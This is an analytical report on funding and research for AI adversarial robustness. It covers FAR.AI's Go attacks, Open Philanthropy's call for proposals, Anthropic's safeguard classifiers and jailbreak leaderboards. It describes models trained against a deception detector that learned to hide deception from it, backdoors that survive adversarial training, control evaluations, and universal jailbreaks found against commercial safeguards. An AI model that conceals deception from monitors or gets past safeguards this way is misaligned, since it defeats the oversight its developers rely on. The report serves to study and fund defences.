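FAR.AI rated the field as a whole low on neglectedness, but like Hendrycks and his co-author, it saw gaps within it. It expected easy early gains especially in research on highly capable or general systems facing realistic attackers. It advised people to choose robustness projects selectively, and suggested work on attacks that can take any form, on language models and superhuman game-players, and on training aimed only at preventing catastrophic failures.

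FAR.AI also wanted to know how robustness changes as models grow. Researchers had measured how average-case performance improves with size and data, but FAR.AI knew of no comparable scaling laws for robustness. If robustness improves more slowly than general ability, the gap between them will widen, and waiting for better models won't help. If it improves faster, the gap may close without much dedicated research. FAR.AI later ran scaling studies on language models, and these bear directly on the dispute about scale. Such studies can be worth funding even in a crowded field, because the results affect how much everyone else should spend.

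FAR.AI acknowledged weaknesses in its case. It wrote that most known attacks cause failures that look like plain incompetence, which suggests that the systems they fool are not yet dangerous. Some flaws in helpers are also harmless. For example, a reward model for a self-driving car might give 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. An attacker with stickers could waste the passenger's time, but the car would still avoid crashes. A helper may therefore only need to be reliable about the worst outcomes, a more modest goal than full robustness.

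### Can people correct the helper in time?

In the online discussion of the agenda, a commenter accepted that robustness mattered for other reasons but denied that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots, depends on it. In this method, people judge a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the main model trains against the reward model. If the main model produces an output that the reward model overrates, that output will appear among the next samples people see. They mark it down, and the reward model learns to score it lower.

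On this view, the reward model only has to be accurate about what the main model currently produces. Developers never need to optimise without limit against any one version of the reward model, because each round of human feedback lets them optimise a little further. Poor robustness then only means people have to label more examples, and larger models seem to need fewer.

One of the FAR.AI researchers behind the agenda partly agreed, but thought the extra labelling could be enormous. The number of corrections stays manageable if the reward model generalises from each one. But if it has to see nearly every trick separately, the number could grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score everything. Deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable, so he saw no reason to expect this accidental version to do better.

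The commenter answered that the method was working well in commercial products. The FAR.AI researcher replied that current training mostly brings out abilities a model has already learned from human writing. Training a model to far outperform people could require many more steps, too many for human judges to keep up with, and the main model might exploit the reward model between corrections.

They also disagreed about whether such exploitation would be dangerous. The commenter expected it to make products worse early enough that companies would have a commercial reason to fix it. If so, philanthropists can leave most of the problem to the companies. The FAR.AI researcher feared that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might only teach that part to hide better.

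In 2026 experiments described on its *Research* page, FAR.AI trained models against a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Some models changed that activity so the detector missed the deception, and others wrote deceptive text with justifications that got past it. This supports the fear that correcting a model can teach it concealment. But combining a penalty for being caught with a strong enough limit on how far training could move the model from its starting point suppressed both strategies. That supports the commenter's claim that developers can get by with limited optimisation, although a strict limit may also restrict what a model can learn.

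In another FAR.AI study, from June 2026, undetected deception fell as models in the open Llama and Qwen families grew, but only when the detector's training data covered the kind of material used to train the main model. Covering such material may be hard for abilities that no model has had before.

Another comment was that weak robustness might be useful, because people could jailbreak a misaligned model into revealing what it has done. The FAR.AI researcher accepted this for main models, though not for helpers, and expected the benefit to be short-lived. He also said he considered robustness largely intractable and was most excited by efforts to build systems that don't need it.

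### Three attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded to the original attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions like those the adversary created. The adversary's win rate fell sharply. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much compute as its original training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the patched program when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others, this one after more than twice as much practice.

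They ran nine rounds of adversarial training, alternately training an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how the original network combines information from small areas of the board. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. More search generally makes the defender much harder to beat.

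| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Variant of the original attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Variant of the original attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Trained separately from the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
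| Nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Variant of the original attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped every new attack, but they made attacks harder, as adversarial training had done for image classifiers. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but it rarely won once the defender searched 4,096 positions. Winning 42% of games at the highest search setting took 26% of the defender's compute.

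Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. A beginner can easily be taught to avoid the original, and a human expert could carry out several of the new versions. After nine rounds of practice, KataGo still hadn't learned to avoid the attack in general. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 positions per move, even though that adversary had never trained against it. So the original type of network isn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play training, which may leave some situations unexplored.

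The nine rounds also partly test the forum argument about correction. Each time, KataGo learned to beat the attacker it had just faced, but further training usually produced an attacker that could beat it again. This favours FAR.AI's view that a learner may need to see each trick separately. However, the attackers usually trained until they were winning most games or had reached a compute limit, whereas the commenter had imagined frequent corrections with only a little optimisation between them. Varying how often the defender is updated would test the disagreement better.

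Finding attacks on KataGo took 18 times as much computing power as training it to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues recommended developing faster ways to find varied attacks. They also suggested training against a population of different opponents, and defences that keep adapting while an attacker is learning. All three are more specific uses of a grant than another round of training against known attacks. They thought that if robustness remained out of reach in a game with fixed rules, it would probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks.

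### How much of FAR.AI is robustness work?

FAR.AI has grown quickly since then. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it reported more than $30 million in commitments made during 2025 and a plan to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It named robustness as one research direction, alongside deception and formal safety cases, but did not say how it would divide staff or money among them. Part of the money is for fellowships, events and a governance team.

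Most of FAR.AI's funding seems to have come from one grant. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* page lists $28.675 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, dated September 2025, for the research team, fellowships and governance, with nothing reserved for robustness. FAR.AI had also used unrestricted funds to pay its staff for work on the 2024 Go study. Counting only grants labelled "robustness" would therefore miss much of the spending on it.

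FAR.AI's publications give a rough idea of the share. Its *News* page lists 16 research posts from January 2025 to September 2026, not counting events and announcements. Ten of them (63%) are labeled either red-teaming and evaluation (nine) or robustness and security (one). Three of those ten are about something else, such as whether models will argue for harmful causes when simply asked. The other seven, 44% of all the posts, deal with how easily safeguards can be broken or removed. If staff time were divided in the same proportions as the posts, seven to nine of the original 15 researchers would be doing this work.

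The estimate is crude because a post may represent anything from a week's work to a year's. It also omits some work on helper models. Four of the other six posts are about deception, including studies of whether a model can learn to evade a lie detector, the kind of failure the 2023 agenda warned about.

The type of robustness work has changed too. In 2023 and 2024, five of 12 research posts had the robustness label and two had the red-teaming label. Most of the recent ones are tests of safeguards that other organisations built, and none of the seven is mainly about a new way to train robust models. FAR.AI now calls itself "an AI security research and adoption non-profit", and much of its security work is testing released models and helping companies fix the problems it finds.

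FAR.AI also makes grants through a programme that Open Philanthropy funded with $12 million. One grant listed on its *Grantmaking* page went to Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, for work on explaining the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess and Go, which is closer to interpretability than to robustness.

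## Grant programmes: Open Philanthropy and governments

Open Philanthropy, which provided most of FAR.AI's recent funding, is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026 under its new name, Coefficient Giving, according to estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest. The 2025 figure is roughly 70% of the total for the eleven funders in the digest. Some of its numbers are guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to each other. Still, researchers whose subject doesn't interest Open Philanthropy have few other places to apply.

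### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It covered 21 research areas in five groups. Staff put a star on the areas they most wanted to fund and a dagger on those where a proposal would have to be unusually good.

| Group | Areas | Starred | Daggers |
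|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Adversarial machine learning came first on Open Philanthropy's list and got four of the eight stars. An even split of the money would have given its five areas about $9.5 million together, close to the $10 million that O'Brien and colleagues asked their experts to imagine spending on a single area. Open Philanthropy warned that the list leaned towards subjects its own evaluators knew and was not meant as a ranking of what matters most. The stars therefore partly reflect what its staff knew in early 2025.

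The funder favoured this group because it thought safety techniques need testing by people trying to break them. One team tries to make a system follow a safety rule with very high reliability, and another team looks for exceptions. Staff thought such testing was necessary to make catastrophic failures unlikely.

They were much choosier about what to test. The table summarises their guide to the research areas, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025).

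| Area | What the funder wanted | What it excluded or ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment (starred) | Inputs that lead a model to pursue a forbidden goal competently | Excluded hallucinations and honest mistakes; ranked prompt injection and deliberate jailbreaks lower |
| Control evaluations (starred) | Tests of whether oversight would stop models that were trying to sabotage their developers | Ranked settings that ordinary security measures can handle lower |
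| Backdoors (starred) | Hidden triggers planted by someone with full access to the model, and ways to detect them | Ranked attackers who can only tamper with human ratings lower, or excluded them |
| Alternatives to adversarial training (starred) | Ways to make a single model keep to its rules in the worst case | Excluded filters and monitors placed around the model |
| Robust unlearning | Removing facts so thoroughly that someone holding the model's weights can't recover them | Excluded methods that hadn't faced that test |

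Projects also had to study language models or produce insights that could plausibly carry over to them. This ruled out most research on image classifiers, so a proposal to raise the CIFAR-10 record by a point would have had little chance of funding.

### Jailbreaks as a test of alignment

Greenblatt argued against prioritising robustness on the grounds that misuse is manageable by other means and that companies will pay to prevent it. Open Philanthropy's interest in jailbreaks had little to do with misuse. Its call focused mainly on the risk that AI systems might develop goals that nobody gave them, and applicants could expect questions about how their projects related to that risk.

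Open Philanthropy gave two examples of rules that researchers had failed to make language models follow consistently: never help a user make a bomb, and never deliberately sabotage the developer. The bomb rule is easy to test today, but nobody can yet run a realistic test of the sabotage rule on a model powerful enough for it to matter. Developers use much the same training methods to instil every rule, so if users keep finding ways around the bomb rule, there is less reason to trust the training behind the sabotage rule.

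This is a good answer to the objection that robustness research is only about misuse, but it has a gap. A misaligned model would break a rule because of its own goals, possibly without anyone attacking it. A successful jailbreak shows that training left an exception a determined attacker could find, but it doesn't show that the model would reach that exception in ordinary use.

Open Philanthropy's preferences partly close the gap. It cared more about inputs that someone might give a model by accident than about inputs containing harmful instructions, and said it was more interested in safety than in security. Its suggestions included searching records of real agents at work for cases where they had pursued an undesirable goal. It also suggested changing parts of the input in published experiments where models seemed to deceive their supervisors, to find out what triggered the deception and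 whether the model was only playing a role.

The funder also wanted a better definition of a "natural" input and suggested using perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to a piece of text. A string of odd characters found by a search program has high perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would exclude it. In the notation of Schwinn and colleagues, this limit changes C(x), the set of inputs that the threat model allows. The researcher still searches for the worst case, but only among inputs that could occur without an attacker.

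The strictest requirement was that the violation be competent. Open Philanthropy wanted to exclude mistakes because it expected them to disappear as developers made models more capable. An agent that misreads its spending limit and overspends has made a mistake, whereas one that splits a purchase into smaller ones to get around the limit, and finds another way when that fails, is competently pursuing a forbidden goal. Most jailbreak studies test only whether the attacker got the model to comply with a request or answer a single question correctly, which doesn't show that the model pursued a goal.

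FAR.AI's work on Go gives reason to doubt that expectation. KataGo's weakness was a mistake rather than a hidden goal, and it persisted even though KataGo played at a superhuman level. A reward model that overrates a bad output is also making a mistake, but the main model still learns from the inflated score. The competence requirement therefore excludes much of what makes helper models dangerous, although applicants could study monitors under the control evaluations heading and flawed human ratings under another.

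The guide also reports that staff had heard models are easier to jailbreak when the task looks fake, for example because the victim's name is John Doe or the website is unconvincing. If so, some studies have overstated how often attacks would work in practice. The funder invited proposals for harder, more realistic versions of AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for testing AI agents.

### Looking for something better than adversarial training

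Open Philanthropy thought that adversarial training on language models generalised poorly and made the models worse at other things. It pointed to three newer methods that might do better. One trains a model to reason through the developer's rules before it answers. Another, circuit breaking, uses a collection of harmful outputs instead of successful attacks. Staff discussed the third, latent adversarial training, in the most detail.

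Ordinary adversarial training needs texts that make the model misbehave, and these are hard to find automatically because nobody can change a word gradually. Inside the model, however, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, and a program can change those numbers gradually. If h is the list of activations for an ordinary input, the attacker looks for the change δ that produces the worst behaviour, subject to

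‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and the developer then trains the model to behave well at h + δ. This is the image attack again, with a similar limit ε, moved from the pixels to the inside of the model. The developer never has to discover a working jailbreak.

The difficulty is in choosing the limit. If ε is large, the attacker finds activations that no real text could produce, and the developer trains the model against an impossible threat. If ε is small, the attacker stays close to familiar inputs, and the inputs behind rare and terrible behaviour may be far from anything in the training data. Open Philanthropy suggested replacing the sphere with an ellipsoid. Write σᵢ for how much the activations of real inputs vary in direction i. The limit then becomes

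(δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … ≤ ε²

If real activations vary ten times as much in one direction as in another, the attacker is allowed to move ten times as far in that direction. This should let the search go further while staying closer to states that real inputs produce. The proposal is specific enough for a small team to test, unlike a general call to "work on robustness".

Open Philanthropy wanted methods that improve a single model, because monitors have defects too and attackers may learn to evade them. Greenblatt's plan for preventing misuse would therefore not have qualified here. But Open Philanthropy hedged by also starring control evaluations, which test arrangements like his for coping with models that aren't robust. In a control evaluation, one team runs the supposedly misaligned models and tries to cause harm, while the other team tries to catch them. Open Philanthropy noted that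 this kind of defence is much easier than preventing every jailbreak, because the attacker has to finish the sabotage before getting caught.

Redwood's injury classifier also influenced this part of the call. The guide cites Ziegler's advice to choose tasks in which only a competent model can cause a catastrophe. One of the guide's example projects, building a model that never helps anyone make a bomb, is narrow enough that success or failure would be clear.

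Backdoors were another way to test alignment methods. Researchers train a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, then see whether other researchers can find or remove the behaviour. Open Philanthropy compared this to a medical challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In one experiment, adversarial training had failed to remove backdoors and had sometimes made them worse. Open Philanthropy wanted this result replicated, because a developer who relied on adversarial training could be unknowingly hiding the problem.

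It was even less impressed with existing unlearning methods, which it thought had failed completely. It proposed a demanding test in which attackers get the model's weights and some of the facts the developer tried to remove, then try to recover the rest. If they succeed, the method only suppressed the facts without removing them. The difference matters most for stolen and open-weight models.

### What changed after 2021

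Open Philanthropy's previous large call, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, closed in January 2022. It covered four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Adversarial robustness was not one of them. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years.

Some robustness projects might have fitted under the first direction. A draft of its guidance mentions adversarial robustness, but only as an example of something researchers can measure. The draft calls for tests of how models perform on unfamiliar inputs, particularly cases in which larger models do worse. According to the draft, applicants should also argue that the failure they want to study will get worse as AI systems become more capable.

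The 2025 requirement for competent violations follows the same principle. In both years, the funder tried to avoid funding work on problems that better models would solve anyway. By 2025, it had come to think that better models would not solve some kinds of jailbreak. Language models had by then become commercial products, and developers who were trying hard to make them follow rules had not fully succeeded. Researchers could study these failures, which hardly existed in 2021.

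Open Philanthropy did fund adversarial robustness research in 2021, a few months before it left the field out of its call. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* records a three-year grant of $330,792, made that August, for early-career research on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety.

Grants from the 2021 call totalled $16.6 million, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), published by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. The interpretability grants went to academics such as David Bau at Northeastern University and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. An earlier Open Philanthropy list puts Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan under measuring risks and Samuel Bowman of New York University under human feedback.

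### What the 2025 money paid for

Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, according to *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025). Jake Mendel makes these grants and wrote the piece to recruit colleagues. The $140 million includes support for whole organisations and projects that staff started on their own initiative, so it is not the total for the call for proposals.

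Few of the grants are easy to match to a topic. Good Ventures lists $1.1 million for Redwood Research to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won two grants under it, according to a university notice copied by the funding-listings site Granted AI.

Latent adversarial training has the clearest funding history. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative Latent Adversarial Training Project* records its $45,000 grant for a project led by Stephen Casper. The funder then starred the method in 2025. Under its new name, it has given Lin Li and Yarin Gal $371,000 for work in the same area, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*. This is about eight times Casper's grant, but small compared with what the funder gives to organisations.

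FAR.AI's three-year grant of $28.675 million equals more than 70% of the planned budget for the entire call. If FAR.AI spends a third of it on robustness, that will roughly match what all five adversarial topics together would have received from an even split of the call's budget. Much of Open Philanthropy's support for robustness may therefore depend on how a few organisations choose to spend general funding. FAR.AI has used Open Philanthropy's money to fund, among others, Wenbo Guo at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for automated red-teaming, and Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland, for making alignment harder to undo with jailbreaks.

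Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have replaced its 2025 list of technical topics, so it's unclear whether the stars on that list still apply. It does expect to make more calls for proposals. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists the tasks for someone working with Mendel in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. They include drafting part of a future call and assessing the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects. It is better to apply Karnofsky's three factors to individual projects than to the whole field, because a method like latent adversarial training can be neglected even when adversarial robustness as a whole is crowded.

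Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, issued a call for proposals in 2026. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, which is enough to build a team. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the foundation's safety grants at about $10 million in 2025 and $20 million in 2026. The projects in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include one on formalising defences against prompt injection and one on defending agents that operate a computer. Open Philanthropy had given prompt injection a lower priority, so the two foundations partly complement each other.

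### Public money

Governments have supported robustness for broader reasons. DARPA treated it as a military security problem in its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It sought defences that would work against wide classes of attack, including attacks the designer hadn't anticipated, and paid for shared software that researchers could use to test them. These two efforts correspond to two of the main complaints about the academic literature, that researchers studied too few kinds of attack and tested their defences badly.

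The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, covered more than adversarial robustness. It supported university research on machine learning systems whose safety designers can establish with high confidence. Such systems can fail for reasons other than an attack, so counting the whole programme as robustness funding would overstate support for the field.

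Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards and also gives grants. Its *Grants* describes a general aim of supporting research on AI security and safety. *The Alignment Project* describes the institute's narrower programme, which funds work to reduce the risks from misaligned systems. The programme offers access to computing power and grants that are typically £50,000 to £1 million. Work on helper models could fit its purpose much more easily than work on stopping criminals from jailbreaking a chatbot.

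The Alignment Project has £27 million from several partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. For the first round, the AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants would average £450,000 if those 60 took the entire £27 million. Fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded, so in alignment research, at least, many more people want to do the work than there are grants to fund them.

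Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that staff had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund, and that the organisation had been short of people to assess grants. Mendel similarly thought his team could give away more if it could hire more grantmakers. If they are right, money was less scarce in 2025 than people who could turn a vague interest in robustness into a good proposal, or recognise one.

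Canadian funding has gone to a project that more closely resembles the older literature. The research organisation CIFAR describes work by Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung on knowledge graphs, which store facts and the connections between them for search engines and chatbots. An attacker could insert false facts into a graph, and the researchers plan to detect and limit such changes, partly through adversarial training. This is a real security problem, but the project is much less connected to the danger of misaligned AI than Open Philanthropy would have required.

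### Funders with other priorities

Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, does not list robustness among his priorities. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the fund gave about $35 million to AI safety in 2025. Most of Tallinn's listed priorities would restrict AI, through speed limits, liability laws, certification of data centres, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also supports some technical work, including safety specifications and controls built into hardware.

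The digest doesn't explain the omission. One possible reason is that someone who expects technical solutions to arrive too late will prefer to buy time. FAR.AI's estimate of a 20% chance that robustness is solved before transformative AI could support that choice, since a delay would help every kind of safety research. A list of priorities also doesn't prove that the fund has rejected robustness projects.

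The AI Safety Fund gave over $5 million to 11 recipients after calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. None of the four subjects is robustness, which is more surprising here because the Forum, which announces the fund's grants, is an association of leading AI companies. Some of the projects are close to robustness, such as Apollo Research's work on monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their developers. The companies may see less need for outside work on jailbreaks because they pay for so much of it themselves.

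### Do grants change what academics do?

The large safety funders mostly fund selected sub-problems. Open Philanthropy put robustness near the top of its list only after excluding image classifiers, simple jailbreaks and honest mistakes. The stars on its list therefore endorse only the remaining work rather than the field in general, so the thousands of papers on CIFAR-10, an image-classification dataset, are not an argument against them.

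The value of this selectivity depends on whether it changes anyone's behaviour. If half the recipients of grants like the $371,000 to Oxford would have done the same research anyway, the funder pays $742,000 for each additional project, and if nine in ten would have, it pays $3.7 million.

The large academic field is an advantage here because many people in it already know how to design an attack and test a defence. A funder may only need to persuade them to change the threat model, which would be quicker than retraining someone from an unrelated subject. Crowding makes another paper on the old problems less valuable, but it also means more people could move to the neglected ones.

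Open Philanthropy's 2025 call invited people who had barely thought about safety, and offered money for new academic laboratories and for the computing power that academics often can't afford. A new professor who hasn't yet chosen a subject is probably easier to influence than one with an established group. The detailed eligibility rules make it harder to relabel an existing project as safety research. For example, a researcher studying which questions a chatbot refuses to answer would have to redesign the study around competent behaviour, and preferably around agents.

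Staff believe their grants redirect people. A colleague of Mendel's commented on his post that he had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Mendel also described an applicant who asked for $10,000 for an experiment and, after several conversations, received $1 million with a collaborator and founded a company. These claims come from people inside the organisation and concern interpretability, theory and software verification. Robustness could be different because academics in the field have plenty of other funders and can publish without help from safety donors.

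The British programme shortlisted 101 projects and funded 60, so the other 41 can serve as a comparison group for judging what the grants changed. If the unsuccessful applicants publish much the same research over the next two or three years, the grants mostly supported work that would have happened anyway. If they return to their previous subjects while the successful applicants stay in alignment, the money changed what people worked on. Coefficient Giving could make the same comparison with its own applicants for each starred topic before it writes another call for proposals.

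## What AI companies already pay for

A grant changes little if someone else would have paid for the work, and AI companies would often pay for robustness work themselves. Greenblatt expected self-interest to lead companies to pay for preventing misuse. If he's right, a philanthropist who funds better defences against jailbreaks is mostly saving the companies money.

If commercial incentives are enough to produce decent safeguards, companies that sell similar models to similar customers should all have them, at least against harms that would make headlines. Anthropic fits this prediction well, but some of its competitors don't.

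### Anthropic's classifiers

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens a main model's inputs or outputs for dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a pair of these classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject, because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to a long series of questions.

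Anthropic started with a "constitution", here a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers. Anthropic translated and paraphrased these and combined them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

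One classifier checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Users can therefore start reading before the whole answer has been checked.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, though the total could be closer to 3,200. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, the best report had answers to five.

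The prototype would have been useless as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Sharma and colleagues then trained a less strict version that used less computing, on chemical weapons alone, and tested it automatically against jailbreaks that differed from those in its training data. It blocked 95% of them, while the main model's safety training alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. So the two results that people usually quote together, thousands of hours of attacks and a tolerable refusal rate, came from different systems. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's bug bounty for the first generation eventually produced one universal jailbreak.

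### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the remaining weaknesses and reduce the running cost. Attackers had exploited the old system's practice of judging questions and answers separately, so the new classifier reads each answer together with its question. This raised the running cost by half, so the team added a much cheaper first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier.

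The cheap check is a linear probe, which reuses the internal activations that the main model computes for every token it writes:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For one medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, the system combines them for suspicious exchanges, giving 55% of the weight to the probe's raw score and 45% to the classifier's.

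| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design: questions and answers judged separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

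Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, and none got it to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic says the design uses roughly 1% more computing power.

The new design is clearly much cheaper, but it is less certain that it is more robust. At the old design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce three or four serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but this compares the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. In the later comparison, the old design refused only 0.073%, so the fall is about a third.

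The bounty programme didn't attract the strongest attackers either. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier in front. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

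Anthropic has made a lot of progress on avoiding needless refusals. Redwood's classifier had to reject a quarter of harmless sentences, while Anthropic's new system refuses about one exchange in 2,000. Outsiders would have struggled to build this system because its probe needs access to Claude's activations, and they couldn't have measured refusals on a month of live traffic, as Anthropic did. Commercial pressure probably helped too, because customers dislike refusals and the company pays for the computing. A grant to build a better filter for a leading company's chatbot would mostly duplicate this work.

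### How long British experts need

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares tests of the safeguards on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and a public jailbreak to get the first model to reliably answer forbidden questions about biological weapons. The second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, or about 40 times as much effort. AISI attributes such improvements to extra layers of defence, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

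AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and seven hours is less than a working day. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, which is somewhat reassuring if amateurs are the main concern. Two unnamed models are also weak evidence of a trend, especially as they may come from different companies. In 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

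Resistance to jailbreaks varies widely by subject, even within one model. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). One reason is that some monitoring models cover only a single subject. Another is that a company can block a subject more easily when it has few legitimate uses. One would expect both from a company following its incentives. Helping someone make a biological weapon would be a public-relations disaster, and few customers would miss that help if it were blocked. But security professionals are paying customers with good reasons to ask a model how to break into a computer.

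Developers differ just as much. Basic public jailbreaks work on some recent models, while others take specialists many hours to break. AISI thinks this depends mostly on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. In data from a public attack competition, it found that models' general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

### The same attacks on four companies

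In July 2026, FAR.AI ran identical tests on the flagship models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Each attack combined techniques mostly from public sources, with 1,000 combinations made at random and another 500 chosen by experts. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

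| Model | Company | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results. It is a statistical lower bound because the testers found no universal jailbreak whose cost they could measure.

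These results are the best evidence against leaving the problem to companies. All four companies would suffer if a terrorist used their model, and Timm and colleagues point out that developers have publicly described the defences that would close the gaps and already use them in products. Google almost certainly had the money to do the same. Among the expert-chosen attacks, ten were universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's previous model, Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model did no better or worse. xAI may have fixed the subject that worried it most and left the rest.

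Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the findings weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because jailbreaks differ in severity. His point is reasonable, since a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure how much damage the answers could do. But severity can't easily explain the gap between models, because all four faced the same requests.

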